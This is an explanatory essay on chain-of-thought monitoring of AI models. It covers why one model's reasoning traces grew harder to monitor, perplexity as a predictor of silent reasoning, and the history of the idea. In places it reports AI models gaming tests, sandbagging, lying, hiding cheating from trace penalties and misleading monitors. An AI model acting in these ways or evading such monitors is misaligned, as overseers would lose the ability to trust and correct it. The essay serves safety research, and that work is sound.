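Hashim reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought the change, if real, might be "the single worst development" so far for AI safety and security. Some researchers object partly because of the precedent. They think no company should give up any monitorability for performance, because a complete ban is a clearer norm than an argument over how much loss is acceptable. On the other hand, the secret mathematics problems suggest that Astra still has to write down long chains of reasoning.

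*Astra is hard to monitor* describes OpenAI's own explanation as alarming too. Developers could stop using recurrent depth if it had caused the decline, but avoiding one design won't help if traces become less useful simply because models become more capable. The post also suggests that training data may now contain many descriptions of AI companies reading their models' reasoning, a possible cause that it says OpenAI left out.

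The post interprets OpenAI's statement in the system card as denying that architecture contributed to the decline at all, but the statement covers only the rise in controllability. Recurrent depth would probably mainly affect what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI's later research found that some architectural changes do improve that.

### Better prediction, less need to write

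In November 2026, OpenAI published a study of how monitorability changes over a model's development. The researchers measured monitorability indirectly, using CoT controllability and no-CoT capability, which is how hard a task a model can do without writing any reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could both increase controllability. Some architectural changes improved no-CoT capability, as did lower perplexity in the base model, which is the model before it is trained to reason.

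Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Researchers usually report its logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ,

where N is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gave every correct token a probability of one half, its log-perplexity would be 0.69 and its perplexity 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better.

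OpenAI had recently published its own figures. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that they come from a fixed sample of company code that OpenAI kept out of training. The perplexities in the table assume natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
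| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive use of chain of thought |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to long-standing mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

Documents often give a result without the working, as in the line "37 × 24 = 888". If a model gives "888" a probability of 10%, that token adds 2.3 to the sum in the formula. If it can do the multiplication inside its layers and gives the token a probability of 90%, the token adds only 0.1. Training to predict text therefore rewards a model for reasoning silently before it writes the answer.

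*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer draganover (2026), collects evidence that models with lower perplexity, meaning those that predict text better, are reliably harder to monitor through their traces. Draganover argues that every improvement in prediction is likely to make monitoring harder, and that changes such as looped layers can add to the effect. The correlation doesn't prove that lower perplexity is the cause, since the models may also differ in size and design. But developers can't easily avoid the problem, because better prediction also makes models more useful.

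OpenAI's figures may help explain why the trouble appeared when it did. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the company's base models improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Progress came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Their perplexity (lower is better) began to fall again with GPT-5.3. Traces may therefore have been so informative in those years partly because models were learning to reason in writing much faster than they were learning to reason silently. The timing isn't exact, though, since GPT-5.5 came after the improvement began and still had very little control over its traces.

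There are also doubts about the measurements. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, suspected that the shape of OpenAI's graph was partly an artefact, and the company acknowledged that its sample was small. On the study's two indirect measures, Inc. Russia reports that models with more control over their traces weren't better at evading monitors in some of OpenAI's tests. OpenAI called both measures imperfect but took them together as evidence that models become harder to monitor as they grow more capable.

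### Training traces to be informative

One response is to train models to write better traces. The method that Bakker and Anwar describe rewards a trace for its mutual information with the model's output, which is

I(T; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | T).

Here T is the trace, Y is the output, H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone reads the trace, and H(Y | T) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose an agent edits the tests in half of its runs. Before reading the trace, an overseer has one bit of uncertainty about whether the agent will do so. If the trace lets the overseer predict with 90% confidence whether it will edit them, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the trace has provided 0.53 bits, while a blank trace would provide none.

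The researchers deliberately damaged three models' traces in different ways: by compressing them, by training the model against a monitor, and by further training on artificial documents. The new training then improved monitorability in all three. In models with undamaged traces, it made unsafe responses easier to predict from the reasoning.

The method deals best with the short and empty traces that caused much of Astra's decline. It may do less for the test involving the patient's opinion, where a trace could predict Astra's answer perfectly by giving arguments for it, yet omit what had shifted the answer. Traces could also carry information about the output in a form that people can't read, unless something else keeps the language ordinary.

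Developers can also make a model reason for longer. This closed much of the gap between Astra and Sol on some tests and makes the trace harder to control, but it incurs the monitorability tax described in the previous section.

A third approach is to predict which kinds of training will make traces harder to monitor. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* compares the reward a model gets for its trace with the reward it gets for its output. If writing the kind of trace that is rewarded also helps the model earn the output reward, training tends to strengthen useful reasoning. The researchers tested their predictions on two tasks, inserting a hidden flaw into code and tracking coin flips, and the predictions matched how monitorable the traces became.

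A developer that intends to leave traces alone can still grade them by accident. OpenAI discovered that it had done this to some traces during reinforcement learning, and it presented evidence that the mistake did little harm. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found that evidence mostly, but not fully, reassuring.

### Letting outsiders check

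Most of what the public knows about Astra's traces comes from the company that sells it. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum recommended that developers create and publish standard tests of how clear, coherent and faithful traces are. In April, OpenAI released many of its test datasets and its scoring code, so others can run the same tests on models whose traces they can see.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers give third parties access to traces and publish four indicators: how natural the traces are, how faithful they are, how well monitoring detects problems, and how much monitoring adds. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them published all four. draganover would also have each company publish how its perplexity figures relate to the length of task its models can do without writing out their reasoning.

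Access to the traces themselves is harder to get. Apollo could see Astra's chain of thought for only two days of its three-day test, and it compared Astra with GPT-5.5 rather than Sol because it had no access to Sol's traces. AISI read some of Astra's raw reasoning, but it planned to rely on summaries for monitoring during its cyber evaluations, and up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. According to Exame, OpenAI also temporarily asked AISI to process full traces only with OpenAI's own models. AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

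The restriction matters for the British test mentioned in the first section, in which a monitor missed more violations after it received the trace. In that test, GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra, a model from the same family. The trace may have misled the monitor because the two models share blind spots, or because its justifications would have persuaded any reader. A monitor from another company could help tell these explanations apart.

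Companies have reason to be cautious about sharing reasoning traces, because detailed reasoning is especially useful for adversarial distillation, in which someone collects a model's outputs to train a copy of its abilities. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, treats the protection of exact reasoning traces as important for cybersecurity. This risk is a stronger argument against releasing traces to everyone than against letting a few evaluators read them under secure conditions.

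### Limits and other evidence

If traces become less informative, overseers will need other evidence. OpenAI found that a model's actions alone would be enough to flag many highly destructive behaviours. Actions are much less useful for detecting sandbagging, because a model that fails on purpose may look the same as one that can't do the task. OpenAI therefore plans to investigate models' internal activations and "confessions", in which a model reports its own misbehaviour afterwards.

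Activations are the most direct substitute for a readable trace, because silent reasoning takes place in them. A probe can examine them even when the trace is empty. But it usually returns only a score for something its designers chose in advance, such as deception, whereas a written trace can spell out a plan. The probe might miss an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour entirely.

In the system card, OpenAI promised not to accept a further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour extends to new situations. It didn't specify the limit, but Pachocki later proposed that the industry adopt one. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, developers would agree on a level of perplexity, alongside other measurements, and not go beyond it until monitoring had reached a definite milestone, such as a successor to CoT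 monitors.

Perplexity is a sensible candidate if it predicts silent reasoning, because a developer can measure it before training a model to act as an agent. But companies divide text into tokens differently and test on different data, so their figures aren't directly comparable. The measure also ignores everything a model learns after its initial training, as thezvi points out. Astra's control over its traces grew during that later training, so a limit on perplexity alone could miss that growth.

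## Was the idea missed, or did it have to wait?

Researchers thought of chain-of-thought monitoring about two years after people learned that language models could write out useful reasoning steps. Models on which it worked well arrived roughly two years after that. Most of the second delay was unavoidable, but some of the research could have started sooner.

### The dates side by side

*Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild*, by Naihin and colleagues (November 2023), appears to be the first demonstration of chain-of-thought monitoring. Their monitor read the written thoughts and actions of AutoGPT, an early agent built on a language model. It was better at catching unsafe behaviour, such as writing dangerous code, when it had access to the thoughts. Sixteen months later, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and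 colleagues, gave the full account of OpenAI's tests on a reasoning model. It also seems to be the first research paper to use the name "CoT monitoring".

| Date | Event | Months since the previous row | Months since July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | GPT-3 users discover prompted chain of thought | – | 0 |
| November 2021 | MIRI proposes training models to write readable thoughts | 16 | 16 |
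| August 2022 | Lanham proposes automated oversight of a model's reasoning | 9 | 25 |
| May 2023 | Turpin and colleagues test whether explanations mention a planted influence | 9 | 34 |
| November 2023 | Naihin and colleagues monitor an agent's prompted reasoning | 6 | 40 |
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview, the first reasoning model | 10 | 50 |
| September 2024 | OpenAI reports results from a CoT monitor on o1-preview | 0 | 50 |
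| March 2025 | Baker and colleagues compare how much cheating monitors catch with and without the trace | 6 | 56 |
| December 2025 | Guan and colleagues publish a broad set of monitorability tests | 9 | 65 |

These are dates of publication, and private work may have come earlier. OpenAI had convincing results on training reasoning models by mid-2023, so the lag listed as zero in the table could have been up to about a year inside the company. Some of the firsts are also matters of degree. Wei and colleagues had already checked in January 2022 whether dots could replace the written steps, which is a partial test of faithfulness.

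A position paper with 41 authors appeared four months after the field's first paper on monitoring a reasoning model. Such papers usually follow years of slow progress. Either many researchers had already been thinking about the method, or the new models suddenly made it worth thinking about.

### An attempt in October 2022

Suppose two researchers read Lanham's post in August 2022 and spend the autumn trying to build the monitor she describes. They pay for access to the best version of GPT-3 open to the public and tell it to act as a shop assistant and think step by step before each reply. In their scenario, the shop has run out of a popular kettle, and they praise the assistant in its instructions for making sales. They want to know whether a monitor can catch it lying about the stock.

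Anyone who tried to monitor a model's reasoning in 2022 would have had a trace to read. The prompt "Let's think step by step" had been public for a few months, and it worked well on the largest models. The trace would also have been legible. Nobody had yet trained GPT-3 with the kind of reinforcement learning that might distort its language, so legible reasoning may have been easier to get then than it is now.

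The second condition, that the written reasoning must be part of the computation, would not be met for this behaviour. Written steps clearly helped GPT-3 with arithmetic, but claiming to have a kettle in stock takes almost no reasoning. The model could lie with or without writing down a plan, so the researchers would be relying entirely on its tendency to write out its reasoning.

By late 2022, some of the models that followed instructions best had learned from human ratings, which may have trained them to write reasoning traces that looked good. The original GPT-3 hadn't learned from ratings, but its trace would only have shown what a shop assistant in a story might think.

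The fifth condition fails most clearly. A chatbot that gives wrong information about kettles does little that needs monitoring, and GPT-3 was too unreliable to work as an agent for long. Real deception would also be rare and hard to tell from error. Suppose the model lies in 10 of 1,000 conversations and the monitor catches eight of those lies. The estimated catch rate is 80%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. To narrow it to ten points either side, the researchers would need about 60 lies, and so about 6,000 conversations. They would also have to show in each case that the model had registered the truth.

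Researchers could have made lies more common by telling the model to deceive the customer. This would have been a useful test of whether the monitor could recognise a stated plan, but it wouldn't have shown whether models write down plans that nobody asked for.

An attempt at chain-of-thought monitoring in 2022 would probably have produced a few striking transcripts but no reliable measure of how often it catches misbehaviour. In March 2023, GPT-4 gave overseers misbehaviour to look for, such as its lie to a TaskRabbit worker. Training models to reason then made the written steps matter more to the result, and this training mostly didn't grade the steps themselves.

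A failed attempt might have set the idea back. In the 2025 talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak argued that researchers sometimes overstate the case against reasoning traces because they test tasks that don't require written reasoning. The kettle experiment has this flaw. If it had gone badly, readers could easily have concluded that models don't reveal their plans, when it would only have shown that a model doesn't need to write out such a simple plan.

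### What didn't have to wait

**Faithfulness tests** needed only a model that could write out its steps. Running Turpin's planted-cue test on 1,000 questions, each asked with and without the cue, would have taken three million tokens at 1,500 tokens per attempt. Even at ten cents per thousand tokens, that would have cost only $300. Anyone with access to a large model could have run it in early 2022, when Wei and colleagues published their prompting method, but the first such test appeared 16 months later.

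At least some **measures of monitorability** could also have come sooner. The score that Guan and colleagues use doesn't require a reasoning model, so researchers in 2022 could have asked a monitor to identify which method a model had used on a mathematics problem, or whether a hint had affected its answer. Tests that depend on spontaneous cheating weren't possible until models began to cheat.

An early measure would have been most useful as a baseline. OpenAI's broad set of tests came out 15 months after o1. The summer before those tests, Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to agree on standard evaluations and publish the results with each new model. If a standard had existed when o1 came out, outsiders might have had comparable scores for every major reasoning model before Astra and been better able to tell whether Astra's decline was sudden.

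Researchers could also have begun studying what outcome-based training does to written reasoning. In 2022 DeepMind published *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, which compared training on final answers with training on the steps. In one comparison, reinforcement learning on final answers made the model's answers more accurate, with a slight but statistically insignificant increase in reasoning errors. The researchers measured whether the steps were correct, and someone could have used the same models to measure whether a reader could still tell from the steps what had influenced the answer.

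**A rule against scoring traces** needed no model, because it follows from an argument that Lanham had already outlined. But in those years several AI companies were arguing for nearly the opposite. DeepMind's paper suggested that rewarding steps could favour reasoning that people understand. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) said that process-oriented learning might be the most promising path to safe and transparent systems. OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) called process supervision "inherently safer" than judging outcomes, because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse.

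People involved disagree about how widely safety researchers shared this view. One later recalled that many at OpenAI wanted outcome-based training because it kept pressure off the chain of thought. They thought that only about five to ten people at Google DeepMind, out of thousands, favoured process-based training on safety grounds. If this is right, people at OpenAI already favoured the rule before the company explained it publicly with o1.

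An earlier public rule would have rested on theory, because showing that a penalty can hide cheating without removing it required a model that cheated during training, which Baker and colleagues had and a researcher in 2022 probably didn't. Even in 2025, Korbak and colleagues thought it plausible that some supervision of the reasoning could make models much safer, and warned that a firm commitment against training on traces might rule this out. Researchers could have agreed sooner, though, that a trace used for training is less reliable as evidence.

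### Four explanations for the delay

#### Nobody spent much on a cheap idea

By August 2022 everything needed for a first experiment was public, and two people with a few hundred dollars could have started one that week. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021) had pointed out that people can monitor models more effectively if the models' outputs faithfully represent what the models understand. Prompted chain of thought was a possible source of such outputs, and Lanham had already put the two together and asked for collaborators.

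*AI Control*, a paper from December 2023, strengthens the case that the idea was neglected. In it, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues studied how a weaker, trusted model could help oversee a stronger one that might be sabotaging code. A CoT monitor does a similar job, but they didn't have a monitor read the stronger model's reasoning. Naihin and colleagues had done this with AutoGPT a month earlier, so the technology was no longer the obstacle.

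People did spend money and time on the idea, which weakens the explanation that it was neglected. MIRI offered more than a million dollars for readable thoughts, and Anthropic published two papers on faithfulness within a year of Lanham's post. Part of the early silence was also deliberate, because MIRI at first kept its project private for fear of making models more capable. Neglect best explains why nobody ran particular experiments for a year or so.

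#### It needed reasoning models

People took up CoT monitoring quickly once there was a good use for it. OpenAI had a monitor running on its first reasoning model by launch day, and about 30 papers on the method followed within a year of the name first appearing. The response to Naihin's paper also suggests this. The paper demonstrated the method on an agent in 2023, and nobody published a comparable study of a reasoning model until 16 months later.

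Researchers had reason to be unexcited about chain-of-thought monitoring before OpenAI announced o1. Six days after the announcement, Zayne Sprague and colleagues released a large review of chain-of-thought prompting. It found that writing out steps gave models up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet little benefit outside mathematics, logic and coding. If a model gains nothing from writing its reasoning down, an overseer can't count on the reasoning to contain much. A monitor for a 2023 chatbot would mostly have read reasoning that the chatbot didn't need for its answers.

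This explains well when the method started to work, but not why the tests that could have been run on GPT-3 came late. Naihin's result also shows that some monitoring was useful before o1.

#### Good arguments put people off

The critics who answered Lanham had warned that training would distort the language models reason in, that faster kinds of reasoning would replace the readable kind, and that it might be too hard to check whether the written reasoning was authentic. If they were right, the method would work on weak models and fail on the dangerous ones. Building it could then be worse than useless, because people would trust it.

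Experiments also supported the worry about language. Korbak and colleagues cite papers from 2020 and 2022 suggesting that language models fine-tuned on outcomes can drift away from legible English. A supporter of the idea in 2022 had no reasoning model to cite against those results.

*Foresight Bias in Patent Law* describes how such scepticism can go wrong when decision-makers refuse a patent because they are too pessimistic and hold an oversimplified view of the future. The view that readable reasoning would lose was too simple in this way. Models that wrote long traces became the best in mathematics and coding, although the critic who raised the problem had expected only a small penalty in those two fields. The prediction about drift also looked too pessimistic in the training runs that OpenAI measured in 2025, but it looks somewhat better now that outside testers have found Astra's traces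 more compressed and sometimes unclear.

The arguments may not have caused much delay. They come from a few comments under one post, and Lanham was working on the subject at Anthropic within months. There is little direct evidence that anyone abandoned a planned experiment because of them.

#### It came free with better models

Korbak told his audience that "we were lucky". Ten years earlier, he said, people in the field expected agents to come from deep neural networks that reasoned in long lists of numbers, so overseers would be able to judge the agents only by their behaviour. Instead, companies trained models on human language and then taught them to reason in it before acting. He stressed that nobody could have been confident this would happen.

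On this account, safety researchers' ideas hardly affected when monitoring arrived. Companies had models write out their steps because the models then solved harder problems. If some way of reasoning in numbers rather than words had worked better in 2023, Lanham's early post would now be only of historical interest. More attention to the idea in 2021 wouldn't have produced o1 any sooner unless it had also made models more capable, which MIRI feared.

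The text was readable by luck, but developers still chose what to do with it. OpenAI gave monitoring as one reason for not training o1's chain of thought to please users. Lanham was counting on developers to keep having models write out their steps, and they did for at least two years.

The second and fourth explanations together account for when the method began to work. The first and third matter only for the preparatory research, which could have been done roughly one to two years sooner.

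### Why it looks obvious now

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, which describes three of the experiments that began the study of hindsight bias. In the first, students read about 150 words describing an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a final sentence stating how the event had ended. Each of these groups was given a different ending, so three of the four endings were false. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the description. The table shows the results for the English-speaking students who read about the war.

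| Ending | Average estimate by students told no ending | Average estimate by students told this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of this experiment with four events, which gave 24 such comparisons. The reported ending seemed more likely in all 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

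In the second experiment, 80 students learned an ending but had to answer as if they hadn't. They still gave the reported ending 9.2 points more than students who didn't know it. In the third, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who hadn't been told the ending. Those who knew the ending guessed 8.7 points higher than those who didn't. Neither gap was significantly smaller than the original gap, so trying to set the knowledge aside made little difference.

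The outcome students were told also affected which facts they thought mattered. One sentence said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students told of a British victory gave it 5.78, compared with 4.28 for those told nothing and 4.11 for those told of a Gurkha victory. Knowing what happened later can affect readers of Lanham's 2022 post in a similar way. Her sentences about tools that scan a model's reasoning in real time stand out today because companies now run such tools, but those sentences came near the end of a post that was mostly about whether the reasoning was authentic.

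Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists three. A 2021 study with 890 participants used the design of Fischhoff's second experiment and found a clear effect. A 2024 study and a preregistered 2025 study didn't find it. The size of the bias in any particular case is therefore uncertain.

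Judgements about inventions may be especially vulnerable to hindsight. *Patently Non-Obvious* (Mandel, 2006) examined how hindsight affects decisions in American patent law, under which an inventor can't patent something that would have been obvious at the time to a person of ordinary skill in the field. *Not So Obvious After All* (Lunney and Johnson, 2012) describes Mandel's method. He used two inventions from real lawsuits, a baseball marked with finger positions to teach pitching and a fishing lure made of plastic mixed with salt. Mock jurors read roughly a page on the existing technology and the problem to be solved. Only some then learned the solution, but all judged whether a solution would have been obvious.

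For the baseball, 24% of participants who hadn't seen the solution thought one would have been obvious, compared with 76% of those who had. For the lure, the figures were 23% and 59%. In another scenario, the materials explicitly suggested combining the existing techniques, and the figures were 49% and 85%.

Jury instructions that warned against hindsight bias didn't reduce it. Zura (2006), in *Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?*, adds that people who called an invention obvious after seeing it were more confident than those who called it obvious beforehand.

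Lunney and Johnson doubt that Mandel's surveys demonstrate a bias. Their doubt is partly reasonable, because seeing a solution gives people real information about how simple it is. A juror who can't think of the solution has no way of knowing that it takes only some ink on a baseball. Similarly, people are right to find "Read what the model writes and flag the bad plans" a simple idea, but it would be a mistake to infer that it was easy to pick out in advance or that it would have worked.

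### What a patent court would ask

Courts have been looking for ways around this problem for more than a century. In an 1897 case that Lunney and Johnson recount, the judges admitted that an improvement to the sewing machine now seemed very simple. They upheld the patent because manufacturers had employed many skilled mechanics for 20 years and none of them had thought of it. In *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), the Supreme Court named several kinds of evidence that can guard against hindsight, including a long-felt but unsolved need, the failure of others and commercial success. Courts have also considered whether experts thought the invention would fail. In the case of a plastic fishing lure containing salt, for example, people in the industry expected the salt to spoil the lure's surface, and it could cause explosions during manufacture.

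People had long wanted a way to see what an AI system was planning. Soares observed in 2021 that many safety proposals already depended on people being able to interpret an AI's thoughts. But until 2020 no capable model reasoned in words, so people couldn't monitor a model's reasoning this way. The delay after that was quite short. It took two years to produce a detailed proposal and a little over three to produce a working demonstration.

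No large group of researchers had spent years trying and failing to monitor a model's reasoning, as mechanics had with the sewing machine. MIRI's project closed without reporting a trained model, but its main obstacle was producing the examples. MIRI, Ought, Lanham and Roger all published related proposals within 16 months of one another, which suggests that the basic idea wasn't hard to think of once models could write out their steps.

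Experts were sceptical, so by this test the idea looks less obvious. Their objections were more specific than those of the lure makers. Most of Lanham's critics accepted that a reader might find something in a trace, but doubted that the trace would be complete and stay readable. Turpin's results, and later Astra's, gave some support to these doubts.

Commercial success, or in this case adoption, came quickly after o1. Lunney and Johnson argue that it is reasonable to judge an invention by how hard it turned out to be to make. OpenAI's first monitor on a reasoning model was easy to make because it was an existing model with a prompt. The hard part was building o1, which OpenAI did for reasons other than monitoring.

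Patent law also has a term, "obvious to try", for ideas that are promising but unproven. As Mandel explains in *A Nonobvious Comparison* (2016), the main American patent court used to count such an invention as obvious only if a skilled person would also have had a reasonable expectation of success. The Supreme Court loosened this rule in 2007, holding that being obvious to try could itself indicate obviousness. Under the older rule, chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have counted as non-obvious in 2022. Lanham said it was worth trying but listed several ways it might prove impossible, and few of her readers would have predicted a high catch rate.

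A judge once proposed picturing the inventor in a workshop with all the earlier inventions hanging on the walls. Lunney and Johnson add that the unhelpful ones must hang there too. A safety researcher in 2022 would have seen Lanham's post beside proposals for interpretability, factored cognition, training from human ratings and eliciting latent knowledge. All of them had able supporters, and nothing showed that hers was the one companies would be using three years later.

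These tests reduce the influence of hindsight but don't remove it. Mandel found that evidence of this kind didn't remove his mock jurors' bias either.

### The opposite mistake

Knowing the outcome can also make a delay seem unavoidable. Fischhoff called the tendency to see a reported outcome as more or less inevitable "creeping determinism". He quoted the historian R. H. Tawney, who thought historians make an existing order look inevitable by emphasising the forces that won. The students in Fischhoff's experiment found reasons even for endings that never happened. Similarly, someone who knows that monitoring took off with o1 can find a reason why each earlier year was too soon.

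One safeguard is to ask what was missing when someone might have taken each step. Outsiders could not have monitored a reasoning model in 2022 because they didn't have one. Nobody could have measured how often agents cheat and say so before there were suitable agents to study. But the planted-cue test did not have to wait until May 2023. The models, prompts and questions were all available after January 2022, and the experiment was inexpensive.

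Monitoring itself also didn't strictly have to wait for reasoning models. Ten months before o1, Naihin and colleagues got useful results from an agent prompted to write out its thoughts. Someone could probably have done the same soon after GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, which would have brought the first demonstration forward by several months. The method's full value still couldn't have been shown before o1.

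This doesn't mean that anyone made a bad decision. Fischhoff warned that it is unfair to blame people for surprises when their information was limited. An extra faithfulness study in 2022 would also have taken researchers' time from other problems, possibly from the interpretability research that overseers now need as traces become less informative.
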